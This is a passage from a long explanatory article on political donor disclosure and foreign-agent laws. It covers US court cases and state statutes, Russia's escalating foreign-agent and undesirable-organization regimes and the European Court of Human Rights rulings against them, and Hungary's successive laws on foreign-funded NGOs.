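These legal challenges have had mixed results so far. In 2021 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the new test to Rhode Island's disclosure law for election spending and upheld it. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed San Francisco to require political advertisements to name the main donors to a campaign's largest donors. The same year the Tenth Circuit ruled for a gun-rights group in Wyoming, where the law required groups to disclose contributions that "relate to" an advertisement. A group that put all its income into one account could not tell which contributions those were. Courts still accept that voters have a strong interest in knowing who pays for election messages, but they now look more closely at how a state identifies the donors.

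### When a subpoena itself is an injury

*Bonta* still let officials subpoena particular charities, a narrower method that the majority had recommended to California. An official can also use such a subpoena against a charity they dislike. The Court considered such a case in 2026.

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious group in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2022 Matthew Platkin, the state's Democratic attorney general, set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which warned consumers that groups like it gave false or misleading information. In 2023, although his office had received no complaints from the public about First Choice, he served it with a subpoena for 28 categories of documents. These included the name, address, telephone number and employer of everyone who had donated since January 2021 by any means other than one web page.

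Platkin later said he wanted to contact a sample of donors to find out whether First Choice had misled them. The group's donation page showed parents with babies, and he thought some visitors might have mistaken First Choice for an abortion provider. A charity can deceive its donors as well as its clients, so the theory is not absurd. But it is odd to look for deceived donors when none has complained, and to need to know where each donor works.

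First Choice sued in federal court two days before the deadline. The judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the group had not yet been injured because only a state court could force it to hand over the documents, and none had. A federal appeals court agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names causes harm from the moment an official makes it until the official withdraws it. After receiving the subpoena, First Choice could tell donors only that their names might stay private. Several donors stated anonymously that they would have been less likely to give if they had known that the attorney general might learn of their donations.

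Platkin argued that the subpoena had no force without a court order, that donors who wanted privacy could donate through the exempt web page, and that a court would soon order him to keep the names confidential. Gorsuch rejected all three arguments. On the second, he reasoned that officials could otherwise push a disfavored group's supporters into whatever channel the officials preferred.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that First Choice may bring its case. It sent the dispute back to the lower courts without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. A group no longer has to wait for a state judge to enforce a demand for its donors' names before asking a federal court for help. This eases the problem that a group under investigation has nothing to appeal, but only where an official has demanded something. The ruling offers little help against accusations in a legislator's letter or a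 hostile press release, because these don't require the group to hand over documents.

The groups that need this protection change with the party in power. According to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*, the ACLU supported First Choice even though it supports abortion rights. Within six months, environmental groups were making similar arguments against a Republican, West Virginia attorney general J.B. McCuskey. In September 2026 his office began sending subpoenas under a consumer protection law to at least four organizations, and two of them, the West Virginia Rivers Coalition and the climate group 350.org, sued. McCuskey's case rested partly on the groups' use of a climate scenario that he considered outdated.

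McCuskey had demanded ten years of files, including unpublished drafts, internal arguments over what to say and the names of organizations that funded the two groups. He dropped the demand for funders' names but kept the rest. On October 29 a federal judge, Joseph Goodwin, barred him for 14 days from enforcing the subpoenas. According to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026), Goodwin noted that McCuskey had not identified any cheated consumer and that neither group sold anything relevant to the subpoenas. The Rivers Coalition has 15 employees and a budget of about $2 million, mostly from foundations and other organizations. Collecting a decade of drafts and emails would be a serious burden for a group of that size, even if no donor's name were disclosed.

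A third recipient, the education fund of West Virginia Citizen Action Group, instead negotiated with McCuskey's office, which withdrew the subpoena and ended the inquiry, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund* (2026). That account comes from the group's own announcement, which did not give the terms.

### The DISCLOSE Act and state privacy laws

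Since 2010, Congress has tried to close the gap that *Citizens United* exposed, mainly through the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats first introduced a few months after the ruling. Recent versions would require any organization that spends at least $10,000 on federal election messages in a two-year cycle to name everyone who gave it $10,000 or more. To keep most of its supporters private, an organization could pay for the messages from a separate account and name only donors to that account. The bill would also cover money that one group transfers to another for election spending.

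The House passed the first version in 2010 by 219 votes to 206. Its sponsors had exempted long-established membership groups with at least 500,000 members, chiefly to stop the National Rifle Association from fighting the bill. Small groups would therefore have had to disclose information that powerful ones could keep private. In the Senate, the bill won 59 votes that September, one short of the 60 it needed. Support became more partisan after that. In September 2022 the Senate split 49 to 49, and no Republican voted for the bill.

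Republicans had not always taken this position. Around 2000, Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky argued that disclosure was a better remedy than contribution limits. A decade later he led the opposition to the DISCLOSE Act, warning that it would expose donors to intimidation. Smith describes such a case in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. In 2008 a group called Accountable America used campaign finance reports to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors, threatening to publicize their names if they kept giving. Smith, a former FEC chairman, is a long-standing critic of campaign finance regulation, but the episode is a clear example of public records being used to frighten donors.

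Republicans had a practical reason to change their minds. Once companies and wealthy individuals could fund unlimited advertising through nonprofits, disclosure threatened many of the donors they relied on. Many liberals who admired the ruling that protected the NAACP's members now saw anonymity mainly as a privilege of billionaires. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Conservatives and Liberals Swap Places on Privacy* makes a similar observation about the justices in *Bonta*, who divided on ideological lines. Groups allied with the Democrats also take a great deal of anonymous money, which complicates the party's support for disclosure.

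More than a dozen states, most of them under Republican control, have passed donor-privacy laws since 2019. These laws typically bar state agencies from demanding a list of a nonprofit's donors, members or volunteers, or from publishing one they already hold. Some make a violation a crime. They usually don't change campaign finance law, and they make exceptions for warrants and court proceedings. In practice, these statutes give many charities the protection *Bonta* gave them under the Constitution, without a group having to spend years in court to get it.

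Donor privacy laws can make it harder to discover that companies seeking state contracts are funding a nonprofit that a governor's friends set up to promote the governor's program. Rick Snyder, Michigan's Republican governor, vetoed a donor privacy bill in 2018 because he saw no problem that it would solve.

### Arizona and the original source

Arizona voters, by contrast, expanded donor disclosure in November 2022, when about 72 percent approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act. It applies to anyone who spends more than $50,000 on advertising and related work in a statewide campaign during a two-year election cycle, or more than $25,000 in any other campaign. The spender must disclose the original source of every contribution above $5,000. An original source is a person giving their own money or a business giving its income, so a nonprofit that passes on what others gave it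 does not count.

An imaginary vote on capping payday loan interest rates shows the difference this makes. The owner of a chain of loan shops wants to defeat the cap but knows that voters dislike lenders, and so gives $300,000 to a nonprofit called Arizonans for Opportunity. A retired teacher who likes the group's work on small businesses gives it $2,000. The group passes the whole $302,000 to a second nonprofit, Desert Families Forward, which spends it on television ads saying the cap would hurt working parents.

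Under an ordinary disclosure law, the advertisement ends with the words "Paid for by Desert Families Forward". A voter who looks up the group's report might find a contribution of $302,000 from Arizonans for Opportunity. The voter probably can't trace the money any further, because Arizonans for Opportunity bought no advertising and has no campaign report. Both groups have filed accurate papers, but the voter still doesn't know that a lender is involved.

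Under Proposition 211, the money moves more slowly because donors must be notified and given 21 days to refuse before anyone can spend it on the campaign. Desert Families Forward asks Arizonans for Opportunity in writing where the money came from. Arizonans for Opportunity has ten days to identify everyone who supplied more than $2,500 of it, so it names the lender but not the teacher. Desert Families Forward then reports the lender as the original source and Arizonans for Opportunity as the intermediary. The advertisement must also name the three largest original donors, here only the lender. If the lender refuses to let the money be used, Desert Families Forward has almost nothing to spend.

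The example is easy because the money arrives and leaves in one large sum. A real nonprofit may receive thousands of gifts for many purposes and pass on a tenth of its budget. It then has to work out whose money it transferred and contact those donors before the campaign is over. Foundations can find this awkward, since many of their grants are for general support and they would rather not appear in an advertisement they did not know about. The right to refuse helps, but it requires a group to plan its campaign spending well in advance.

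The law also defines campaign spending broadly, to include advertisements that only mention a candidate in the months before an election, as well as the research and polling behind them. An organization that publishes a critical report on a legislator's record might need to check its donors even if it never asks anyone to vote. Donors may seek an exemption if disclosure would create a serious risk of physical harm to them or their families. The loss of a job or customers, which counted in the NAACP's favor in 1958, would not be enough. A group that violates the law can face penalties of up to three times the amount it failed to disclose.

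Two conservative groups, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, challenged the law under the state constitution, whose guarantees of speech and privacy they consider stronger than the federal ones. A trial judge dismissed their case in 2023, and the state court of appeals upheld the dismissal in 2024. The Arizona Supreme Court then agreed to hear the case. Americans for Prosperity brought a separate federal case, which a judge dismissed in 2024, and the group appealed.

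There is a strong case for tracing donations in a campaign like the one over payday loans, where a single interested party supplies nearly all the money and conceals its role by using two friendly-sounding names. Tracing is harder to justify for a nonprofit that does many things and occasionally comments on a candidate. Arizona applies the same thresholds to both, although $50,000 is high enough to exempt most volunteer groups.

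### Foreign money in ballot measures

Federal law has long banned foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, directly or through others. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), reasoning that a country may reserve its self-government to its own people, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. The ban does not apply to green-card holders, who are permanent residents. In 2021, in a case about a mining company's spending in Montana, the Federal Election Commission decided that the ban does not cover spending on ballot measures because those votes do not elect candidates. The decision left states to regulate that spending.

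Ohio acted after a series of defeats for its Republican leaders. In August 2023 voters rejected a proposal to make the state constitution harder to amend, and in November they approved an amendment protecting abortion rights. The Sixteen Thirty Fund, a left-leaning 501(c)(4) in Washington, gave millions of dollars to the winning side in those campaigns. It also supported a redistricting amendment due on the ballot in November 2024.

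One of the Sixteen Thirty Fund's largest donors is the Berger Action Fund, which has given it more than $200 million since 2016. The Berger Action Fund is a nonprofit financed by Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who lives in Wyoming. Wyss had not said publicly whether he held American citizenship or a green card. Supporters of a new law considered this enough to show that a foreigner was helping to rewrite Ohio's constitution.

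The connection was real, but it proved less than they claimed. The Sixteen Thirty Fund raises money from many donors and supports hundreds of projects. The Berger Action Fund has said that it forbids recipients to spend its grants on electing or defeating candidates. That restriction would not by itself rule out spending on ballot measures, and if Wyss pays for a group's office and staff, the group can spend another donor's gift on advertising. But the same reasoning would make any organization with a foreign donor a channel for foreign influence, whatever it did with the money. Critics of foreign foundations that fund climate groups make much the same argument.

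Ohio Governor Mike DeWine called a special session in May 2024, and the legislature passed a ban that he signed in June. It makes it a crime for foreign nationals to spend money for or against a state ballot measure, directly or through someone else. The ban also covers green-card holders, who may give money to presidential candidates but could be prosecuted for giving even $50 to a campaign about Ohio's constitution.

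OPAWL, an Asian American feminist group in Ohio, sued with several permanent residents. On August 31, 2024, the day before the law was to take effect, federal judge Michael Watson blocked the part that covered permanent residents. He thought that part was likely to violate their First Amendment rights, since they pay taxes and can serve in the armed forces. In October, a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit allowed Ohio to enforce the whole law while the case continued. The majority thought the state could probably treat permanent residents like other foreign citizens in regulating who pays for political campaigns.

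The law did nothing about anonymous donations from Americans. The largest donor to the campaign against the abortion amendment was the Concord Fund, a conservative nonprofit that doesn't publish its donors either. A rule like Arizona's would have revealed who was behind both funds. Ohio's Republicans chose a rule that applied to their opponents' best-known donor but let their own side's donors stay anonymous. Keeping foreign money out of campaigns over a state's constitution is a legitimate aim that many voters of both parties share, but the choice of rule suggests that the legislature cared about whose donors it would affect.

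Concern about foreign spending extends beyond Republicans. In Maine, Hydro-Québec, a company owned by the government of Quebec, spent more than $20 million on a dispute over a power line that ended in a 2021 referendum. Two years later, 86 percent of the state's voters approved a ban on election spending by foreign governments and by companies at least 5 percent owned by one. A federal judge blocked the law in 2024, and the First Circuit upheld that order in 2025, largely because the law would have barred a company with a small foreign stake from election spending even if its other owners were American.

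Kansas adopted a stricter version of Ohio's approach in 2025. A donor to a campaign over a constitutional amendment must certify that it has not knowingly accepted more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the previous four years. The rule applies to all of the donor's income, so a nonprofit that took a $150,000 research grant from a foreign national could not give to the campaign, even if it could prove that the whole grant went to research.

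## Russia: from a label for NGOs to control of individuals

Russia passed its foreign-agent law in July 2012, a few months after large protests against a disputed parliamentary election. At first it applied only to nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) that took foreign money and engaged in "political activity". They had to register with the Justice Ministry, label their publications, pay for a yearly audit, and report every three months on how they spent their foreign money. By 2022, after several amendments, the ministry could list almost any critic of the government as a foreign agent, including people who had received no money from abroad.

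### How officials read the 2012 law

Neither of the law's two conditions limited officials much. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022) describes how officials applied both to 73 Russian groups. The court hears complaints against governments that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights.

The activities officials counted as political included cleaning riverbanks, distributing free condoms and syringes, and criticizing a ban on watering gardens with drinking water. The law exempted science, culture, health care, nature protection and charity, but in practice the exemptions gave groups no protection. Baikal Wave, an environmental group, worked in an exempt field, but when it commented on a state decision about the environment, officials said it was expressing opinions on government policy, which they counted as political.

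The law set no minimum for foreign money and did not require any link between the money and a group's political activity. Officials treated one group as foreign-funded because a hotel in Oslo had refunded an overpayment for conference rooms. Foreign money also still counted as foreign when it came through a Russian intermediary. A branch of the historical society Memorial in Yekaterinburg had no foreign donors, but another Memorial organization, already on the register, had paid the branch's electricity and telephone bills.

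Because the law applied even without instructions from abroad, an NGO could not clear itself by proving that it chose its own projects.

### From organizations to individuals

Almost no group volunteered to register. In June 2014 an amendment let the Justice Ministry add groups without their consent, which made the refusals pointless. Later amendments blocked other ways out, such as working without a legal entity or publishing as an individual. The main versions of the law compare as follows:

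| | Who could be listed | Main duties | Label | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | NGOs with any foreign money and "political activity" | Register, report up to four times a year, pay for an audit | On all publications | Fines of 300,000 to 500,000 roubles for not registering or labeling; up to two years in prison for deliberately avoiding registration |
| 2017 | Foreign media with any money from abroad | The same as for NGOs | On all material, from 2020 in type twice the size of the text | From 2019, fines of up to 5 million roubles |
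| 2019 and 2020 | People with foreign money who spread listed media's material (2019) or engaged in politics (2020); informal groups (2020) | For individuals, report activities and personal spending every six months | On every message, including personal social media | Maximum prison term raised to five years |
| 2022 | Anyone with foreign "support" or under foreign "influence" who engages in politics, publishes for the general public or gathers military information | Reports, plus exclusion from many jobs and public roles | On all material, and in dealings with officials | Fines, blocked websites, closure; up to two years in prison for repeated violations |

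The 2020 amendments also applied to people who were not on the register. A newspaper or website that mentioned a foreign agent had to add a notice of that status or pay a fine.

The law of July 2022 replaced all the earlier ones, and people and groups no longer need to receive foreign money to be labeled foreign agents. "Support" now includes organizational help and advice on methods, and "influence" includes persuasion. A Russian under a foreigner's influence can count as a foreign source. Read literally, the law covers a teacher who changes her mind about a policy after talking to a Finnish colleague and then writes about it online. Too many people fit this definition for the ministry to list them all, so it has to choose, and the law gives it no rule for choosing.

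### Golos, Dynasty and Memorial

Golos, Russia's best-known independent election monitor, went through nearly every stage of this process. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, had awarded it a prize named after the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, but Golos returned the money. A judge fined it anyway in April 2013 for failing to register. In one appeal, a court reasoned that Golos had shown "the authority of an owner" over the money by refusing it.

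A higher court overturned the fine in September 2014 because it found no evidence of foreign funds. But the ministry had already put Golos on the register on June 5, one day after gaining the power to do so. When Golos applied for removal, a judge refused because Golos had received money from a Russian colleague who had received money from abroad. In July 2016 a court dissolved the association for repeatedly breaking the foreign-agent law.

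Its members carried on as a movement with no legal status. The ministry listed the movement in 2021, and then many of its regional coordinators individually. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), which decided 107 later complaints, describes some of the payments officials relied on against election monitors. Veronika Katkova had received about 54 euros from another Russian monitoring group, which the authorities had listed and closed over a donation of less than 3 euros. Artem Vazhenkov had cashed in his airline bonus miles with a foreigner.

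The Dynasty Foundation had no foreign donor. Dmitry Zimin, who made his fortune in mobile phones, set it up in 2002 to pay for research grants, science teaching and popular science books in Russia. In May 2015 the ministry put it on the register. The ministry treated Zimin's money as foreign because he kept it in accounts abroad. It counted Dynasty's support for Liberal Mission, a foundation that organized lectures and publications on politics, as political activity.

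Zimin said he would not spend his own money under the brand of a foreign state he could not identify. A court fined Dynasty 300,000 roubles in June, and it closed in July. It had planned to spend more than 400 million roubles that year. Most of the scientists, teachers and publishers who lost this support had done nothing the ministry called political.

Memorial's case shows how a labeling rule can be used to close an organization. International Memorial documented political repression in the Soviet Union, while the Memorial Human Rights Centre recorded present-day abuses. Officials fined International Memorial and its chairman for failing to label social media posts, a series of books, an online database of Stalin's victims and a board game about Soviet history. Fines in the two organizations' cases totaled about 6 million roubles.

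On December 28 and 29, 2021, two Russian courts ordered Memorial and its Human Rights Centre to dissolve. They held that the groups had concealed their foreign-agent status from the public by omitting required labels, although anyone could look it up in the Justice Ministry's register. A prosecutor also told the Supreme Court that Memorial portrayed the Soviet Union as a terrorist state, and prosecutors accused the Human Rights Centre of justifying extremism and terrorism.

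The Strasbourg judges later found that the dissolutions rested mainly on Memorial's failure to label some web pages, at a time when the rules did not yet formally require labels, and to stamp one book at a book fair. An organization that publishes thousands of pages will always miss a label somewhere, so officials could use the rule to bring a case against Memorial whenever they wanted. Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize less than a year after the dissolutions.

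### Undesirable organizations

In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Grigory Melkonyants, a co-chair of Golos, to five years in prison, and Golos closed two months later. Prosecutors said he had organized the work of a European network of election monitors that Russia had banned. The charge came from the law on "undesirable organizations", which is separate from the foreign-agent law and much harsher.

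That law, passed in May 2015, lets the Prosecutor General ban a foreign or international organization as a threat to the constitutional order, defense or security. A foreign agent may keep working if it accepts the label and files its reports, but an undesirable organization must stop working in Russia. Russians who take part in its activities face fines and then up to four years in prison, and organizers face up to six. The law deters Russians from working with a foreign partner instead of labeling those who do.

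In *Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law contained no explicit criteria for deciding which activities were undesirable and too few safeguards against abuse. Prosecutors did not have to tell an organization that they had banned it.

Officials now use the two lists together. Russia's Justice Ministry added Natalia Arno to the foreign-agent register on December 4, 2026. She heads the U.S.-based Free Russia Foundation, according to Meduza's *Moscow adds Natalia Arno, head of the U.S.-based Free Russia Foundation* (2026). In its notice, *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), the ministry accuses her of spreading false information about government policy, opposing the war in Ukraine, helping to create and distribute foreign agents' material, and dealing with undesirable organizations. It also notes that she lives abroad, but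 does not mention foreign money.

### Restrictions since 2022

The 2012 law required foreign agents to make disclosures. The 2022 law also bars them from holding public office, supporting candidates, organizing rallies, working in state schools and universities, and teaching anyone under 18. They cannot receive state grants or government contracts. As with pornography, shops must sell foreign agents' books in opaque wrapping with an "18+" sticker.

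Parliament has since concentrated on their income and on the remaining ways of reaching an audience:

- Since March 2024, Russian companies may not advertise with foreign agents, which cut off the main income of many journalists on YouTube.
- Since March 2025, foreign agents' Russian income from royalties, rent or the sale of property must go into special accounts, which they cannot use until the ministry removes them from the register.
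- Since September 2025, they may not do educational work even for adults.
- Since October 2025, prosecutors can bring a criminal case after one earlier fine. Previously they had to wait for two.

Russia may next extend its controls to people who give money to foreign agents. Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry seeks bank records on ‘foreign agents’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ministry published a draft order that would make banks tell it who sends money to foreign agents' accounts. The order would give the state the names of their remaining supporters, much as Alabama sought the names of the NAACP's members.

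The register passed 1,000 names in 2025, counting those the ministry has since removed. The ministry usually adds names on Fridays. Seven of its notices between July and early December 2026 added 38 names (24 people and 14 organizations or projects). At that pace every week, it would add about 280 a year, so the total was probably well over 1,200 by December 2026.

The recent additions to the foreign-agent list have little in common except disagreement with the government or contact with people who disagree. In July, before September's parliamentary election, Russia's Justice Ministry listed Boris Nadezhdin, who had tried to run for president in 2024 on an anti-war platform. The ministry said he had contributed to banned or listed media, spread false information and called on people to attend unauthorized rallies. A week later it added the Libertarian Party of Russia, and in October an association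 for German culture. The ministry sometimes cites money too. In September it accused P. A. Ivanov of taking support from foreign sources, but this was only one of several accusations.

### What Russians hear in the words

The Russian government has defended the law as an ordinary transparency measure. It argued in Strasbourg that people have a right to know when foreigners pay for political activity, and that a sovereign state may want to know too. It said it had followed other countries' example, including the United States with FARA. It said that an "agent" is simply someone who carries out tasks for someone else, and that registration did not stop any group from speaking.

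Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the law on April 8, 2014. It held that the label "foreign agent" only identified a particular kind of participant in politics and did not suggest that the group threatened the state. The government relied on this ruling to dismiss the term's bad reputation as a Soviet stereotype that no longer meant anything. The court also let judges impose fines below the legal minimum, but parliament then barred them from going below half of that minimum.

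Surveys of Russians are strong evidence against the claim that the label is neutral. In December 2016, 60 percent of respondents had negative associations with "foreign agent", 30 percent had neutral ones and 3 percent had positive ones. In 2023 a state-owned pollster, the All-Russian Centre for the Study of Public Opinion, found that 61 percent defined foreign agents as "traitors spreading lies about our country for money from unfriendly States", while 16 percent saw them as defenders of citizens' rights whom the authorities wanted to intimidate. The pollster presumably supplied the elaborate wording of the first answer, which may have inflated the figure. By then respondents had also lived through more than a decade of official hostility to foreign agents and a year of war, so the 2023 survey does not show how the phrase sounded in 2012. Still, the government kept using, and then shortened,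 a label that most people took as an insult.

The same survey asked what people would do if the ministry listed a media outlet they liked. About 24 percent said they would stop using it and 14 percent said they would use it less, while 46 percent said it would make no difference. People often mispredict their own behavior, but a few reports describe what people actually did. Some homeless people refused shelter from a humanitarian group because they did not want help from foreign agents. Four schools and colleges told another group they no longer wanted to work with it, and a border guard department stopped cooperating with environmentalists who had helped it catch poachers.

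Each government's lawyer at the Strasbourg court has the title of "Agent". Russia objected so strongly to the word that the court agreed to call Russia's lawyer a "representative" instead.

### The reasoning in Strasbourg

The judges in *Ecodefence* accepted transparency as a legitimate aim and said that a state might need stricter rules where substantial foreign money goes into elections or political movements. They objected to how Russia had pursued that aim.

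The judges first found the law too vague. A group could not predict what officials would call political or foreign, and Russian courts did nothing to make those decisions more consistent. The judges accepted that one part of the law was clear enough, because any NGO with any foreign money knew it might be at risk. But that part assumed that a donor controls everyone it pays, and the law gave groups no way to disprove this. The authorities had not shown in any of the cases that a group acted on a foreigner's orders or in a foreigner's interests. The label, which was meant to provide transparency, was therefore misleading as well as damaging.

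The government also failed to show why it needed the law. Since 2006 every Russian NGO had published a yearly report that listed its foreign funding separately, and officials could not identify any gap in that system. The new law required much the same information four times a year, and the judges could not see how the public would learn more from this than from the yearly report.

The extra work was expensive. An audit cost between 50,000 and 250,000 roubles, whatever the size of the group. The ministry inspected foreign agents every year and other NGOs every three years. The fine for a late report was 3,000 to 5,000 roubles for an ordinary NGO and 100,000 to 300,000 for a foreign agent. Woman's World, a group in Kaliningrad, told a court that it had no money for an audit, and the court fined it 100,000 roubles for not having one and for filing reports late.

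In *Kobaliya*, the court applied the same reasoning to the later versions of the law, which Krupskiy (2025), in *Kobaliya and others v. Russia*, calls more draconian. The judges added that the state was forcing people to spread a message about themselves that they believed to be false. The required notice was also so long that it almost filled a post on some social media sites. The judges saw no good reason for the ministry to publish individuals' tax and social security numbers, or to make them report money from their own relatives. They compared the label to the way past authoritarian regimes had marked out groups for discrimination, and concluded that the law "bears the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". The court's summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), says the law's purpose was to punish and intimidate.

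That is unusually strong language for this court, and Russia did not answer all of the complaints because it stopped responding to new ones after March 2022. But the judges relied largely on fines, listings and court orders that the Russian authorities had issued. The government had defended the law in the earlier cases, but it produced no evidence of foreign control.

### Why the rulings changed little

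The European Court of Human Rights received the first complaints in 2013 and gave its judgment on June 14, 2022. By then, many of the groups that had complained no longer existed, and the International Bar Association's *Russia* reported that the judgment had come "too late".

Russia was also outside the system that would have made it comply, because the Council of Europe, the organization behind the court, had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Three days before the judgment, President Putin signed a law under which Russian authorities would not carry out the court's rulings that took effect after March 15. The new foreign-agent law, with its wider definition, followed one month after the judgment.

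The authorities had ignored the court even before that. On December 29, 2021, the court asked Russia to suspend the dissolution of Memorial until it could decide the case. Russia's Supreme Court refused, and officials struck International Memorial off the register of legal entities in April 2022.

The judgments still have some value as a public record and as a basis for claiming compensation. The largest award in *Kobaliya*, 955,440 euros, went to Radio Liberty's Russian service and its director, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *Russia Lost Another Case at Strasbourg Court on "Foreign Agents" Legislation*. Fines for missing labels had already bankrupted the Russian operation of the broadcaster, which is funded by the US government. The court can still rule on events before September 16, 2022, when Russia ceased to be bound by the Convention, but Nadezhdin and Arno, whom the ministry listed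 in 2026, cannot take their cases there.

### What happened to NGOs and their money

Early counts of closures were fairly low. In July 2015 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner found that at least 20 NGOs had stopped all or part of their work because of the law. The commissioner also counted at least 189 court decisions, of which at least 28 favored the NGOs and at least 121 went against them. Golos's experience suggests, however, that winning in court could do little to help an NGO.

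These figures leave out groups that cut back their work or closed to avoid the register. The Moscow Helsinki Group, one of the country's oldest human rights organizations, never appeared on it. To stay off, it gave up foreign money, dismissed staff, canceled its annual training courses and monitored fewer regions. Two other groups dissolved themselves before the ministry could list them.

A Russian legal institute told the court that NGOs that stayed on the foreign-agent register spent an estimated average of 273,000 roubles a year more than other NGOs. This was a nuisance for large organizations, but it could equal most of an employee's annual salary at a small one.

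State money for NGOs meanwhile grew quickly, from 1 billion roubles in 2011 to 7 billion in 2017. The government presented this as a replacement for foreign grants, but it could name only two of the groups in *Ecodefence* that had won a presidential grant in 2018, for research on palliative care and labor rights. Independent researchers found that the largest recipients between 2013 and 2015 included the Russian Orthodox Church, youth groups aligned with the Kremlin, and a bikers' club and an amateur hockey league that Putin favored. The number of NGOs or their total funding could therefore rise while groups that criticized the state lost most of their funding.

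It is harder to say how much of that loss the label caused. Russia expelled USAID in 2012, and from 2015 the threat of being listed as "undesirable" drove out several private foundations. A group that lost its American grant in those years might have lost it even without the foreign-agent label.

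## Hungary: three attempts inside the European Union

Between 2017 and 2025, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary tried three times to control groups that took money from abroad. Hungary, unlike Russia, belongs to the European Union, so Orbán's critics had a stronger court to turn to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a member state in the Court of Justice in Luxembourg for breaking EU law. The court cannot annul a national law, but a government that loses has to change it. If it refuses, the Commission can return to court to seek fines.

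### The 2017 act

Parliament passed the first law in June 2017. Orbán had accused groups funded by George Soros, a Hungarian-born American billionaire, of political meddling. RFE/RL reported that Soros called the campaign against him "distortions and lies" meant to create a false external enemy.

The law applied to any association or foundation that received 7.2 million forints (about €20,800) or more from abroad in a year, directly or through others. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020) sets out what such a group had to do:

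- Within 15 days, it had to register with a court as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad".
- It had to display that description on its website and in its publications.
- Each year it had to declare its foreign support, and name every foreign donor who gave 500,000 forints (about €1,500) or more.

A ministry published the list of registered groups online. If a group did not comply, a prosecutor had to warn it twice and then ask a court to fine it between 10,000 and 900,000 forints (€30 to €2,700). The fines were small, but if the group kept refusing, the prosecutor could ask the court to dissolve it.

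The law exempted sports associations, religious organizations and groups that represented national minorities. These exemptions do not seem to have served transparency. A birdwatching society with a foreign grant had to register, but a church with a large foreign income did not, even though the church can influence more voters.

The Hungarian law was milder than Russia's. It applied only to groups whose foreign funding reached a minimum sum, let them leave the register after a year below that sum, and avoided the word "agent". But it was also broader in one way, because it covered groups that did nothing political.

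### Why the court ruled against it

The Commission opened its case in July 2017, a month after parliament passed the law, and the judges ruled on June 18, 2020. They began with the free movement of capital rather than free speech. The EU treaties forbid unjustified restrictions on moving capital between member states, or between them and the rest of the world, and a donation from abroad is a movement of capital. The judges considered the law indirectly discriminatory because it treated donors differently according to where they lived, even though it never mentioned their nationality.

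Hungary replied that its authorities could monitor domestic donations more easily, that the duties were neutral, and that few donors gave enough to be affected. The judges did not accept that donors living abroad were in a relevantly different situation. They thought that the label, the publication of names and the threat of dissolution would together make people distrust the groups and discourage donations.

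Hungary also objected that the Commission had no evidence that donations had fallen. The judges answered that they could find a breach by analyzing the text of the law. This made the case much easier to win than one that depended on proving a chilling effect, but the ruling therefore does not show how many donors the law deterred.

The judges accepted that transparency can be a good enough reason for a government to restrict capital. They agreed that some groups have a significant influence on public debate, and said that a state may treat money from outside the EU more strictly than money from inside it. But Hungary had not explained why its rules should cover every group above the threshold instead of only those with such influence. According to the law's preamble, foreign support might endanger the country's political and economic interests. The judges objected that the law presumed this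 of all foreign donors and everyone they supported.

Hungary's fallback argument was public security, and it cited the growth in foreign funding of its civil society groups from 68.4 billion forints in 2010 to 169.6 billion in 2015. The judges required proof of a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" and found that the increase was not enough. They added that a threshold of €20,800 was far too low for a threat of that kind.

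The court also found that the law violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The law limited the groups' freedom of association by making their work significantly harder, and it limited donors' privacy by making their personal details public. Hungary had argued that people who give money to influence public life should expect less privacy, as public figures do. According to the court's summary, *The restrictions imposed by Hungary on the financing of civil organisations* (2020), none of the aims Hungary cited could justify these limits.

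### What replaced it in 2021

The government was slow to comply. Months after the ruling, a state foundation that distributes EU education grants rejected an application from a group in Pécs because it had not registered under the 2017 act. In February 2021 the Commission took the first step toward asking for fines. Parliament repealed the act that May, almost four years after passing it.

The repeal came with a new law that required the State Audit Office to report every year on associations and foundations with assets of at least 20 million forints (about €55,000 at the time). The new law required no label, applied whether the money was Hungarian or foreign, and kept the exemptions for sports, religious and minority groups.

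The new law addressed the court's complaint about discrimination, but not really its complaint that the old law had failed to single out influential groups. Assets are a poor measure of influence, since an animal shelter that owns a building may have more assets than a group that drafts half the opposition's amendments. The new law also let an auditor of public money ask for the internal records of groups that received no public money. Still, the burden was much lighter than under the 2017 act, and groups could keep operating under it. If Hungary had stopped there, the result would have been a fairly clear success for the court.

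### An office that could only investigate and publish

In December 2023 parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which began work on February 1, 2024. Its task was to identify people and organizations whose activities served foreign interests and might influence voters or democratic debate, particularly if they had foreign support. The office could request any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities, and publish its findings, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Kokott* (2026). Euronews (2024) reported that Hungary's secret services had to help it.

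The office could not fine anyone, close a group or put it on a register. The same act made it a crime to use banned foreign money in an election campaign, punishable by up to three years in prison, TVC News reported. The police and the courts were responsible for enforcing that provision.

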